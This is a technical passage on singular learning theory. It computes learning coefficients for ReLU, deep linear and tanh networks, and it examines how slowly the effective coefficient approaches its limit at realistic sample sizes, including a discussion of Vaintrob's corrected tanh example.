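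A model with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and 1 output has $11{,}000 + 1{,}001{,}000 + 1{,}001 = 1{,}013{,}001$ parameters, so a regular model of that size would have $\lambda \approx 506{,}500$. If the generating network has 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 1 output, it has $55 + 6 = 61$ parameters, which gives $\lambda_{\mathrm{ReLU}} = 30.5$ for bounded inputs. In the general case, an extra term of $995/2$ brings the total to 528.

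To prove the theorem, Nagayasu and Watanabe choose a region of parameter space on which $K(w)$ is at most a constant divided by $n$. The integral $\int e^{-nK}\varphi\,dw$ is then at least a constant times the prior probability of that region, so it remains to show that the region is large. In this region, some of the model's units copy the generating network, with every copied weight and bias within $1/\sqrt n$ of its correct value. ReLU never enlarges the difference between two numbers, so the output error is of order $1/\sqrt n$. $K$ is quadratic in that error, so it is of order $1/n$.

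The redundant units have negative incoming weights and negative biases. Since the previous layer's outputs are never negative, a redundant unit always receives a negative total input and outputs zero, so its weights can vary over a whole interval without changing the function. The additional layers pass the signal along through weights close to the identity matrix, and the output layer undoes any distortion this introduces. Only the 61 copied parameters must become more precise as $n$ grows. Each contributes a factor $n^{-1/2}$ to the volume, and hence $\frac12\log n$ to the bound.

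The first hidden layer is an exception because its inputs are the data, which can be negative. If the data are unbounded in every direction, a ReLU unit with nonzero incoming weights is active somewhere, so the weights leading out of a redundant unit must be small instead, which produces the extra term. The region in the published proof does not give 528 for this example, because it leaves those outgoing weights free when the generating network has one hidden layer and the model has more. Making them small for all five units that carry the signal through the second hidden layer requires $5 \times 995$ precise weights and raises the bound to 2,518. If the output unit is also a ReLU, a single unit can carry the signal, and a region built that way gives 528.

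The 30.5 is slightly too high even for the generating network on its own. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU unit by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged. This makes one parameter redundant for each of the five units, so $\lambda$ is at most $(61-5)/2 = 28$. An exact formula for networks with one hidden layer, given by Aoyagi (2025) in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, agrees. It removes the silent units, divides the rest into groups, and adds up the coefficients of one small linear network per group. Here there are five groups of one unit each, and with ten inputs each group contributes 5.5, for a total of 27.5. Aoyagi's network has no output bias, which accounts for the remaining 0.5.

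### What the constant contains

For bounded inputs, $\lambda_{\mathrm{ReLU}}$ does not depend on the model's size, but $C$ does. In the proof, $C$ includes minus the logarithm of the prior probability that all the redundant parameters lie in their allowed intervals. If the prior treats the parameters as independent and symmetric around zero, each parameter that must be negative adds at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to $C$. The example has 995 redundant units in each hidden layer, with 11 incoming parameters each in the first and 1,001 in the second. All 1,006,940 of these parameters must be negative, so $C$ is at least about 698,000.

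At $n = 60{,}000$ the term $\lambda_{\mathrm{ReLU}}\log n$ is 336. If the true function has a mean square of 1, always predicting zero gives an excess loss of ½ per sample, or 30,000 in total. The theorem's bound is more than twenty times that total.

The proof's $C$ is much larger than necessary. Weights that lead out of a silent unit have no effect, so a redundant unit in the second hidden layer needs only a negative bias and negative weights from the five active units. With nonnegative inputs, this leaves $995 \times (11+6) = 16{,}915$ sign restrictions, which contribute about 11,700 to $C$. The bound is then useful at 60,000 samples, but $\lambda_{\mathrm{ReLU}}\log n$ is still a small part of it and would exceed 11,700 only at about $n = 10^{167}$. Another hidden layer of 1,000 units adds about 4,100 to the constant and nothing to the coefficient. Even with this improvement, $C$ grows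 in proportion to both width and depth.

This does not prove that the true free energy is so large. The region requires every redundant unit to be silent by itself, but the contributions of many active units can also cancel. A prior that gives smaller weights to wider layers would also make the sum of those contributions smaller. However, Nagayasu and Watanabe conclude that the Bayesian generalization error is "bounded by a constant defined by the data-generating distribution". Their theorem supports this only for the $\lambda/n$ term, and only if the error has an asymptotic expansion, a condition they state.

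They argue that the same inequality holds for data that no ReLU network generated, if the model is large enough to contain a parameter whose excess loss over the true distribution is $o(1/n)$. This condition is demanding because the required accuracy increases with $n$. For most functions, the approximating network inside the model then has to grow with $n$, and $\lambda_{\mathrm{ReLU}}$ increases with the number of parameters in that network.

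### Deep linear networks

Each layer of a deep linear network multiplies its input by a matrix and applies no activation function, so a network with $L$ layers computes a product of $L$ matrices and can represent only linear functions. Its loss is still highly degenerate, because many different sets of matrices have the same product. Deep linear networks are the only family of deep networks with a complete formula for $\lambda$ and $m$. The formula assumes that the true function is also linear, with a rank $r$ no larger than the width of the narrowest layer (*Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, 2024).

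Aoyagi gives the formula for arbitrary widths. It simplifies when all layers, including input and output, have the same width $H$. Write $M = H - r$ for the width that the target doesn't need. As soon as the network has at least $M$ layers, and $M \ge 1$,

$$\lambda = \frac{r(2H-r)}2 + \frac{M(M+1)}4, \qquad m = M(L-M)+1 .$$

The first term is half the number of free parameters in a matrix of rank $r$. The second comes from the spare width and does not depend on $L$. If the layers have biases, $\lambda$ rises by $H/2$, because the biases affect the output only through their combined shift. For width 10, no biases and a true function equal to zero, the general formula gives the following values.

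| layers $L$ | parameters $d$ | $d/2$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 37.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 27.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 27.5 | 901 |

Depth lowers $\lambda$ until the tenth layer and has no effect afterwards, unless the target has full rank, in which case $\lambda$ is 50 at every depth. Widening raises $\lambda$ up to a limit. *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2008) restates an older theorem that, for two layers with 10 inputs and 10 outputs, gives 37.5 for 10 hidden units and 50 for 20 or more. At 1,000 hidden units the network has 20,000 parameters, and $\lambda$ is still 50, half the number of entries in the matrix it has to learn.

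Aoyagi infers from the falling coefficient that the divergence between the true distribution of the data and the model's also decreases with depth, and offers this as one theoretical reason why deep linear networks work well. The inference uses only the leading term. In the last row of the table, with 60,000 samples, $\lambda\log n$ is 303 and $(m-1)\log\log n$ is 2,158, a difference of $-1{,}855$. As with the chain of ten scalar weights, the $H=1$ case of the same formula, the constant must offset this negative sum, so it contributes at least 1,855, about six times the leading term. At this sample size, knowing $\lambda$ gives almost no information about the free energy.

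*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) reports sampling-based estimates of the learning coefficient that match the theoretical values in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

### Smooth activation functions

A tanh unit cannot be silent the way a ReLU unit can. It outputs zero for all inputs only if its incoming weights are exactly zero, and so redundant tanh units contribute to $\lambda$. The simplest case is a network with one input, one output and $H$ hidden units,

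$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^H a_i\tanh(b_ix),$$

when the true function is zero. The formula that authors usually give is

$$\lambda = \frac{i^2+i+H}{4i+2}, \qquad i = \lfloor\sqrt H\rfloor .$$

The formula for $\lambda$ follows from a general theorem in Aoyagi's 2008 paper, applied with one output and no units in the true network. The theorem gives the exponent near the parameter where all the $b_i$ are zero. This exponent determines $\lambda$ because other parameters that give the zero function have larger exponents. For $H = 128$, the exponent is 5.65 near $b_i = 0$ and 8.2 where all units share one nonzero $b$.

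A short volume calculation shows where the formula comes from. Expanding tanh in powers of $x$, the coefficient of $x^{2j-1}$ in $f$ is proportional to $\sum_i a_ib_i^{2j-1}$. For the loss to be below $\varepsilon$, each of these sums has to be smaller than about $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Let all the $b_i$ be of size at most $t$, which has prior probability of order $t^H$. The $j$-th sum is then at most of order $t^{2j-1}$. If that is already below $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the condition costs nothing, and otherwise it restricts the $a_i$ to a fraction $\sqrt\varepsilon/t^{2j-1}$ of their range. Choose $t$ so that $t^{2i+1} = \sqrt\varepsilon$, which leaves exactly $i$ conditions in force. The volume is

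$$t^H\prod_{j=1}^i\frac{t^{2i+1}}{t^{2j-1}} = t^{H+i^2+i} = \varepsilon^{(H+i^2+i)/(4i+2)},$$

and it is largest when $i$ is the integer part of $\sqrt H$.

With 128 hidden units, $i = 11$ and $\lambda = 260/46 \approx 5.65$, while half the number of parameters (256) is 128. For large $H$, $\lambda$ grows like $\sqrt H/2$, so it is unbounded, but it is only about 500 with a million hidden units.

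The calculation also shows that, at $\varepsilon = 1/n$, the input weights that dominate the volume have size $t = n^{-1/(4i+2)}$, which is $n^{-1/46}$ for 128 units. The argument assumes that $t$ is small, but with 60,000 samples it is 0.79, and reaching 0.1 would take $10^{46}$ samples. This is relevant to the dispute over whether the formula describes this network at practical sample sizes.

For more inputs and outputs, exact values are mostly unknown, but Kurumadani (2026) derives upper bounds in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*. They hold for one hidden layer without biases, bounded inputs and an analytic activation function with $\sigma(0) = 0$, provided that certain functions of the input are linearly independent. Let the model have $N$ inputs, $M$ outputs and $H$ hidden units, and let the generating network have $H^*$ hidden units. Each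 of the $H^*$ needed units adds $(M+N)/2$ to the bound. To find what the $H-H^*$ redundant units add, one lists, for every output, each monomial in the inputs whose degree occurs in the Taylor series of the activation function. One then counts monomials from the lowest degree up until their degrees sum to $N(H-H^*)$, the number of input weights of the redundant units, or the count reaches $M(H-H^*)$, the number of their output weights. The last monomial may be counted fractionally, with its degree scaled to match. The redundant units add half of this count.

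For the one-input tanh network with 128 units, the calculation subtracts the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on from 128. The first eleven sum to 121, and the remaining 7 is 7/23 of the twelfth, which is 23. Half of 11 + 7/23 is about 5.65, the exact learning coefficient. Kurumadani also considers parameters where redundant units duplicate a needed unit instead of having weights near zero. With one input and one output, these duplicates give the smaller bound on the learning coefficient for tanh networks with at most nine redundant units.

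For a tanh network with ten inputs, one output, five needed units and 995 redundant ones, the bound is $27.5 + 497.5 = 525$, compared with $d/2 = 5{,}500$. The ten inputs have 10 monomials of degree 1, 220 of degree 3 and 2,002 of degree 5. The 995 of lowest degree have a total degree of 4,495, which is less than the 9,950 input weights of the redundant units, so the bound is the same as the one obtained by making the 995 redundant output weights small. Each redundant unit adds $1/2$ to the bound until there are about 157,000 of them, when the total degree reaches the number of input weights. Up to that point the bound grows linearly with the width, unlike the ReLU coefficient for bounded inputs.

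The true coefficient may be smaller than Kurumadani's bound. For example, if the activation function is the identity, the true function is zero, and all three layers have the same even width $H$, the bound is $H^2/2$ and the exact value is $3H^2/8$.

### When the target needs the whole network

In all these examples a small coefficient requires a true function that is simple relative to the network. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, shows that for networks with activation function $x^r$, whose outputs are polynomials in the inputs, $\lambda$ is half the dimension of the family of functions and $m = 1$ when the true function is a typical member of the family. If only finitely many parameters compute such a function, apart from the rescaling of hidden units, this dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of independent rescalings.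 The coefficient is smaller if some parameter that computes the true function has more directions in which the function does not change to first order than a typical parameter has. The smallest example is $f(x) = ba^rx^r$, for which $\lambda$ is $\frac12$ when the true function is nonzero and $1/(2r)$ when it is zero.

The set of functions that a network can compute may itself have singular points, and Graziani proves that $\lambda$ need not be lower there. Where two smooth branches of the set cross, for instance, $\lambda$ can keep its typical value, because each parameter lies on only one of the branches.

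By the same kind of count, $\lambda$ in the ReLU example depends strongly on the true function. If the true function used all 2,000 hidden units of the large model, and rescaling were the only freedom left, $\lambda$ would be $(1{,}013{,}001 - 2{,}000)/2 \approx 505{,}500$, and $\lambda/n$ would be 8.4 with 60,000 samples. The earlier figure of 30.5 is for the same network fitted to data from a true function with 5 hidden units.

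For such simple data, the coefficient determines how fast the forecast's total excess loss, $\mathbb{E}[F_n] - nS$, eventually grows. When the coefficient is 30.5, every tenfold increase in $n$ adds about 70. The constant limits how much excess loss can build up before this slow growth begins. With the improved constant of 11,700, the theorem's upper bound on the average excess over 60,000 samples is about 0.2 per sample, whereas the coefficient alone would give 0.006.

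## How many samples does it take before the coefficient settles?

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is a limit, and a network trained on a finite data set may be far from it. To see how far, write the complexity term of the free energy, without sampling noise, as

$$A(n) = -\log\int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

Its slope against $\log n$ is the effective coefficient from the two-parameter example:

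$$\lambda(n) = \frac{dA}{d\log n} = n\,\langle K\rangle_n ,$$

where $\langle K\rangle_n$ is the average of $K$ over the prior reweighted by $e^{-nK}$. So $\lambda(n)/n$ is the average excess loss of a parameter drawn from that distribution. If the power law for the prior volume held at every loss scale, $\lambda(n)$ would equal $\lambda$ at every $n$. With two parameters the gap at 60,000 samples was small, 0.42 against 0.5. With thousands of parameters, it can be much wider.

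### Ten thousand parameters and no singularity

Take a regular model in which every calculation is exact. It has $d$ parameters with a standard normal prior, and

$$K(w) = \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^d h_iw_i^2 ,$$

where $h_i$ is the curvature of the loss in direction $i$. The integral splits into $d$ one-dimensional Gaussian integrals, each equal to $(1+nh_i)^{-1/2}$. Therefore

$$A(n) = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^d\log(1+nh_i), \qquad \lambda(n) = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{nh_i}{1+nh_i} .$$

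Direction $i$ contributes almost nothing to $\lambda(n)$ when $n$ is well below $1/h_i$ and almost ½ when $n$ is well above it. So $\lambda(n)$ is about half the number of directions along which the posterior after $n$ samples is distinguishable from the prior.

Now let $d = 10{,}000$ and $h_i = 1/i^2$, so the curvatures run from 1 down to $10^{-8}$. The limit is $\lambda = d/2 = 5{,}000$.

| $n$ | $\lambda(n)$ | share of the limit |
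|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 78 | 1.6% |
| $10^6$ | 735 | 15% |
| $10^8$ | 3,927 | 79% |
| $10^{10}$ | 4,983 | 99.7% |

With as many samples as parameters ($n = d = 10{,}000$), $\lambda(n)$ is a sixty-fourth of its limit. As long as $\sqrt n$ is much smaller than $d$, $\lambda(n)$ grows like $\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt n$, so the free energy also grows like a power of $n$ instead of a logarithm. At $n = 10{,}000$ the complexity term $A(n)$ is 153, but the approximation $\frac d2\log n$ gives 46,052. Adding the constant term, $\frac12\sum\log h_i = -82{,}109$, gives $-36{,}057$, which is impossible because $A(n)$ cannot be negative.

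These values leave out sampling noise, but they are exact with noise included if each sample is a measurement of every $\sqrt{h_i}\,w_i$ with independent unit-variance Gaussian noise and the true parameters are drawn from the prior. The expected free energy is then exactly $nS + A(n)$ for every $n$. If the true parameters are all zero instead, noise lowers the slope at finite $n$ but does not change its limit.

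This model has no singularities, so singularities are not what delays the limit. A large $d$ does not delay it either if every direction is equally well determined: with all $h_i = 1$, $\lambda(n)$ is within 1% of $d/2$ at 99 samples, whatever $d$ is. Usually, though, adding parameters spreads a limited amount of curvature over more directions. Let $T = \sum h_i$ be the total curvature. In linear regression with unit noise, for example, $T$ is the mean squared length of the input vector. Because $x/(1+x)$ is concave, an even spread of the total gives the largest possible sum, and so

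$$\lambda(n) \le \frac d2\cdot\frac{nT}{d+nT} .$$

Reaching 90% of the limit therefore takes at least $9d/T$ samples. If $T$ stays fixed while $d$ grows, the required $n$ grows at least in proportion to $d$. In the example, $T$ is 1.64 and the bound is about 55,000 samples, but the actual requirement is about 280 million because the curvatures are very uneven.

### Sample size as inverse temperature

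*On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) uses an analogy with statistical physics to derive a quantity closely related to $\lambda(n)$. A physical system at inverse temperature $\beta$ occupies a state of energy $E$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta E}$, and the partition function is the sum of these exponential factors over all states. The marginal likelihood has the same form, with parameters as states, the training loss as energy, the prior as the density of states and $n$ in place of $\beta$. A small sample therefore corresponds to a high temperature, at which many parameters remain plausible.

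Every quantity that physicists derive from the partition function then has a statistical counterpart. The average energy becomes $U = \partial_n F_n$, the increase in free energy per sample, which LaMont and Wiggins identify with the loss in leave-one-out cross-validation. The heat capacity, which measures how fast energy rises with temperature, becomes the learning capacity

$$C(n) = -n^2\,\partial_nU .$$

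Applied to $A(n)$, this definition gives

$$C(n) = \lambda(n) - \frac{d\lambda(n)}{d\log n} .$$

$C(n)$ agrees with $\lambda(n)$ where $\lambda(n)$ is flat, and is smaller while $\lambda(n)$ is rising. In the 10,000-parameter example, $C(n)$ is 39 at $n = 10{,}000$, half of $\lambda(n)$.

The physical counterpart of $\lambda = d/2$ is the equipartition theorem, under which every degree of freedom with a quadratic energy contributes ½ to the heat capacity, however stiff or loose it is. The theorem fails in real matter when some degrees of freedom "freeze out" at certain temperatures. LaMont and Wiggins show that the same happens to parameters. For the unknown mean of a $K$-dimensional normal distribution they obtain

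$$C = \frac{K}{2\,(1+N_0/n)^2},$$

where $N_0$ is the variance of the data divided by the variance of the prior, or roughly the number of samples that the prior is worth. At $n = N_0$ the capacity is a quarter of its limit.

Their singular example is a mixture of two exponential decays whose three free parameters are two rates and a mixing proportion. They computed the capacity numerically at $n = 100$. When the data came from an even mixture with rates 1 and 10, the capacity was 1.5, the regular value. When one component had proportion zero, it was 0.61. They interpret this as a model with effectively one parameter, which would give 0.5. The exact limit is probably higher, because near its optimum the mixture has the same loss geometry as Watanabe's three-parameter network, which gives $\lambda = 3/4$ if the prior is bounded.

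The capacity can level off and then change again as the number of samples grows. For example, if the unknown means must be whole numbers, the capacity stays near the regular value while the uncertainty in each mean is much larger than 1, then falls to zero once the samples identify each mean with near certainty.

### Measuring learning capacity in trained networks

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, estimated $C(n)$ for networks trained on standard data sets. The definition needs only the test loss at many sample sizes, so they did not have to sample from a posterior. For most data sets they used 14 sample sizes between 200 and 50,000. At each size they drew four random subsets of the data, split each into five folds and used stochastic gradient descent to train five networks per fold from different initializations, which gave 100 networks per sample size. Differentiating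 a noisy loss curve amplifies the noise, so they fitted a smooth curve to the test losses and differentiated that.

At the largest sample size, 50,000 for images and 2 million for the text collection WikiText-2, the results were as follows.

| network | data | weights | $C(n)$ | share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected, 100 hidden units | MNIST, even or odd digit | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.8% |
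| LeNet (small convolutional) | MNIST, even or odd digit | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.5% |
| AllCNN (convolutional) | CIFAR-10 photographs | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 1.7% |
| Wide-ResNet (residual) | CIFAR-10 photographs | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 1.9% |
| RNN (recurrent) | WikiText-2 | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 0.04% |
| LSTM (recurrent) | WikiText-2 | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 0.1% |

The capacity also depends on the data. In one experiment, a fixed random network labelled synthetic inputs whose variances shrank exponentially from one direction to the next. The same fully connected architecture had a capacity of 1,117 when the variances shrank slowly and 70 when they shrank quickly.

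For many of the networks, $C(n)$ was flat at small $n$, rose steeply and became flat again at large $n$. The exceptions were AllCNN and the LSTM, whose capacities were still rising at large $n$. At small $n$, different architectures had the same capacity on the same data.

The regular example predicts the flat part at small $n$, since few directions are distinguishable from the prior. A second measurement supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues counted the directions in which a trained network's loss curves more sharply than a threshold proportional to $1/n$. This count comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which provides guarantees on test loss. Its rank correlation with the learning capacity was 0.99 for the fully connected network on MNIST, but only 0.2 for LeNet, which is not statistically significant.

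It is less clear that the flat part at large $n$ is the limit. The curve they fitted to $C(n)$ is a sigmoid in $\log n$, which levels off regardless of the data. They report similar results with a polynomial, but they also constrained that fit so that $C$ could only increase. An alternative estimate based on posterior sampling gave much larger capacities and no levelling off at large $n$ on CIFAR-10.

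The test losses also give reason to doubt that $C$ has reached its limit. If it had, the test loss would be a fixed floor plus $C/n$. For the Wide-ResNet, $C/n$ is 0.12 and the test loss is 0.43, so the lowest loss this architecture could reach, even with unlimited data, would be 0.31. That is hard to believe for photographs that people label with little disagreement. More likely, the excess loss is still falling more slowly than $1/n$, in which case $C$ would keep growing with more data. Overconfident predictions may also explain part of the gap, since the loss of a single trained network is not that of a Bayesian forecast.

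Even a genuine plateau in $\lambda(n)$ need not be the last one. Suppose that a regular model has 10 directions of curvature 1 and 9,990 of curvature $10^{-12}$. Then $\lambda(n)$ is 4.95 at 100 samples and only 5.5 at 100 million, so anyone who measured it over that range would conclude that $\lambda$ is about 5, although the limit is 5,000. Chen and colleagues equate learning capacity with Watanabe's coefficient and describe their method as a way to compute it, which is correct only in the limit of infinite samples. At 50,000 samples, their method measures the effective complexity at that sample size, which is arguably more useful for predicting test loss.

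### A tanh network that learns zero

In these examples $\lambda(n)$ is either easy to compute or $\lambda$ itself is unknown. To compare the two in a singular network, the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob chose a case in which Watanabe's theory applies without reservation. His post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (SLT stands for singular learning theory) considers

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{128}a_i\tanh(b_ix)$$

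with normally distributed inputs and a true function of zero. The network has 256 parameters. Vaintrob accepts that free energy controls generalization in the Bayesian setting, and that sampling-based estimates of its slope are useful. His objection is to interpreting those estimates as the geometry of a singularity. He thinks this works for some highly symmetric tasks on linear and shallow quadratic models, and for models with around 20 parameters.

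His argument starts by splitting the network's output into Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials $p_0, p_1, p_2, \dots$ that are uncorrelated and have mean square 1 under the normal distribution. If $c_k$ is the coefficient of $p_k$ in $f$, then

$$K(w) = \frac12\sum_kc_k^2 .$$

Only odd $k$ contribute, because tanh is an odd function. The coefficients shrink quickly. Near zero, and apart from a slowly varying factor, $p_k(x)$ oscillates like a wave of frequency $\sqrt k$. The average of a smooth function against such a wave is of order $e^{-\delta\sqrt k}$, where $\delta$ is the distance from the real line to the nearest point in the complex plane at which the function blows up. For tanh that point is $i\pi/2$. A unit with input weight 1 therefore has

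$$c_k^2 \sim e^{-\pi\sqrt k},$$

and a unit with a smaller input weight has even smaller coefficients, since its $\delta$ is $\pi/(2|b|)$.

Mode $k$ affects the fit only if $nc_k^2$ is not small, which requires $n$ to be around $e^{\pi\sqrt k}$ or larger. So $n$ samples can detect modes up to about $k = (\log n/\pi)^2$, half of them odd. If each detectable mode adds at most ½ to the effective coefficient, then roughly

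$$\lambda(n) \lesssim \frac{(\log n)^2}{4\pi^2},$$

which is about 3 at 60,000 samples.

Vaintrob went further and conjectured that $\lambda(n)$ is proportional to $(\log n)^2$ until it reaches $\lambda$, which would make the free energy grow like $(\log n)^3$ over that range. He estimated $\lambda(n)$ by sampling at a range of values of $n$, and the square root of the estimates rose linearly with $\log n$, as the conjecture predicts. He warns that sampling at large $n$ is notoriously finicky and that the measurement may be flawed.

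Vaintrob took the limit to be $\lambda = 64$. The function is zero whenever all 128 output weights $a_i$ are zero, whatever the input weights are, and fixing 128 parameters gives an exponent of 64. He believed that the singular point where the input weights also vanish did not lower this value. To reach 64, the network would need 128 detectable odd modes, the last of them $k = 255$, which by the rule above requires $e^{\pi\sqrt{255}}$, or about $6\times10^{21}$, samples. He concluded that the singularity becomes visible only at data sizes "larger than the size of the visible universe."

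### The corrected coefficient

A commenter on the post pointed out that the true coefficient is far below 64. Vaintrob, who had misremembered the coefficient as half the width, agreed and added that Watanabe had emailed him the same correction. The exact formula gives 5.65 for 128 units, as the volume calculation for tanh networks showed. Watanabe (2026) has since studied the same problem of learning zero with a tanh network in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, and quotes the same formula.

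Vaintrob replied that the main problem remained after the correction, because the free energy still stays below the singular prediction until $n$ is very large. The commenter was inclined to accept this, but noted that it depends on the coefficient growing with width, which does not happen in a two-layer linear network. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks and added that an activation function with few powers in its Taylor series also has a low coefficient. Kurumadani's upper bound is consistent with this, since it is lower when the powers in the series are higher. For example, with the powers 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the bound for 128 units is 3.4 instead of 5.65.

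Vaintrob's estimate becomes far smaller with the corrected value. An effective coefficient of 5.65 needs 12 detectable odd modes instead of 128. The twelfth is $k = 23$, which takes $e^{\pi\sqrt{23}}$, or about 3.5 million, samples to detect. Data sets of that size are ordinary, so by this rule reaching the limit would not take an astronomical number of samples.

However, the rule gives only a minimum, because it assumes that the network can adjust each detectable mode independently. Tanh units with input weights between $-1$ and $1$ are too similar for that. Watanabe compares networks that learn all their weights with networks whose input weights stay at random values, and the second case allows a better estimate. With the $b_i$ fixed, the network is linear in the $a_i$, and the model is regular. Its excess test loss is, to leading order, $1/n$ times

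$$\frac12\sum_{h=1}^{128}\frac{n\nu_h}{1+n\nu_h},$$

where the $\nu_h$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of average products $\tanh(b_hx)\tanh(b_kx)$. This is the $\lambda(n)$ of the regular example, with eigenvalues in place of curvatures, and its limit is 64. So 64 is the correct coefficient for a network that cannot change its input weights.

The remaining figures for this network are rough estimates, and the exponent in a figure such as $10^{17}$ could be off by a few. For input weights spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$ and normal inputs, the largest eigenvalue is about 20, and each one after it is roughly 30 to 100 times smaller than the last. At 60,000 samples, only three or four eigenvalues are large enough to detect, and $\lambda(n)$ is about 2. It is about 3 at a billion samples and reaches 5.65 at around $10^{17}$. In this calculation $\lambda(n)$ grows almost in proportion to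 $\log n$, which suggests that Vaintrob's $(\log n)^2$ is an upper limit rather than the actual rate. Letting the input weights vary changes $\lambda(n)$ little at small $n$, because three or four detectable modes barely constrain 128 input weights.

The coefficient $\lambda(n)$ reaches its limit of 5.65 at $10^{17}$ samples, but it must then overshoot that value before settling there. Watanabe proves that, for every $n$, the expected free energy of the fully trained network is at most the average free energy of networks with fixed random input weights. The same inequality holds without sampling noise and, with the eigenvalue estimate, limits the complexity term at $10^{17}$ samples to about 120. The asymptotic formula gives $\lambda\log n \approx 221$, plus a constant that the volume calculation puts close to zero. For the complexity term to approach the formula's value, its slope in $\log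 n$, which is $\lambda(n)$, must exceed 5.65 over a long range of $n$.

The volume calculation holds only for small input weights, so it also indicates when the return is complete. At this precision, inputs up to about $|x| = 5$ or 6 matter, so the weights must be below about 0.2. Their typical size is $n^{-1/46}$, which is 0.43 at $10^{17}$ samples and does not reach 0.2 until about $10^{32}$.

Vaintrob's "astronomical" still holds after the correction, although his own rule no longer supports it. The practical error is much smaller than he thought. At 60,000 samples, the singular prediction of the excess loss, $\lambda/n$, is too large by a factor of about 3, but with $\lambda = 64$ the factor would have been more than 30.

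The slow approach to the limit also affects Watanabe's conclusion that learning the input weights gives a much smaller excess test loss than keeping them fixed, even though it adds parameters. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, his leading terms are at most about $13{,}737/n$ for the fully trained network and $500{,}000/n$ for the one with fixed input weights. His theorem assumes far fewer hidden units than samples, but for smooth activation functions this condition is not enough for the leading terms to be accurate. His one-input problem has normally distributed input weights and inputs spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, the reverse of the case estimated above. Since tanh depends only on the product $b_ix$, the leading eigenvalues are about the same in both cases. With 128 hidden units and 60,000 samples, or nearly 470 samples per hidden unit, the coefficient with fixed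 input weights is about 2, far below its limit of 64. At that sample size the two ways of training predict almost equally well, and the difference he describes appears only at much larger $n$.

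## What happens when the degeneracy is only approximate?

The learning coefficient depends on how $K$ vanishes at its exact minimum, so two data distributions that are indistinguishable at any realistic sample size can have very different coefficients. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* points out that losses with the same zero set can have low-loss regions whose volumes shrink at different rates. For example, $w^2$ and $w^4$ are both zero only at $w = 0$, but their coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4.

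Special values also occur in ordinary statistical models. Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measurements by a few hidden factors. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) gives a formula for $\lambda$ that holds for almost every true covariance matrix with a given number of factors. For the one-factor model, the paper also identifies exceptional covariance matrices at which $\lambda$ is smaller. An arbitrarily small change to such a matrix can restore the usual value.

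### One parameter and a small quadratic term

Consider a regression with one parameter $w$, a true function of zero, unit noise and

$$K(w) = w^4 + \varepsilon w^2 .$$

Let $f(x) = \sqrt2\,w^2e_1(x) + \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,w\,e_2(x)$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are uncorrelated functions with mean square 1. If the true function is zero and the loss is half the squared error, the excess loss is $w^4 + \varepsilon w^2$. When $\varepsilon = 0$, $\lambda = 1/4$. For any positive $\varepsilon$, however small, the quadratic term dominates close enough to the minimum, so $\lambda = 1/2$.

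The two terms are equal at $w^2 = \varepsilon$, where the loss is $2\varepsilon^2$. The posterior explores losses of about $1/n$, so it cannot detect the quadratic term until $n$ is around $1/\varepsilon^2$. The whole transition can be calculated. With $t = n^{1/4}w$, the exponent $nK$ becomes $t^4 + st^2$, where $s = \varepsilon\sqrt n$, and integration by parts gives the effective coefficient

$$\lambda(n) = \tfrac12 - \langle t^4\rangle ,$$

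where the average uses weights $e^{-t^4-st^2}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the values are as follows.

| $n$ | $10^3$ | $10^4$ | $10^5$ | $10^6$ | $10^7$ | $10^8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda(n)$ | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Someone with 10,000 samples would measure a coefficient close to 1/4 and conclude that the model is singular. Treating the model as singular gives accurate predictions at that sample size, although its true coefficient is 1/2.

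Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the same example, with $c^2$ in place of $\varepsilon$, to argue for measuring the coefficient at a finite loss scale. (They put the switch at a loss of about $c^{1/4}$, but equating the two terms gives $c^4$.) They want to count the parameters that matter to a trained network's behaviour and regard small differences in its output as noise, so their effective parameter count is twice the coefficient at a chosen noise level. They call the choice of level an open problem and suggest, for example, basing it on the variation between networks trained from different random seeds.

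### A small change to the true function

The same delay occurs in large networks. Suppose that the true function changes from $f^*$ to $f^* + g$, where $g$ has a small mean square $\|g\|^2$. Since $\frac12(p+q)^2 \le p^2 + q^2$, the new excess loss is at most $2K(w) + \|g\|^2$. The complexity term $A(n)$ of the free energy then satisfies

$$A_{\text{new}}(n) \le A_{\text{old}}(2n) + n\|g\|^2 .$$

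The free energy of the changed problem is at most that of the original problem with twice the data, plus a term that stays negligible while $n$ is well below $1/\|g\|^2$.

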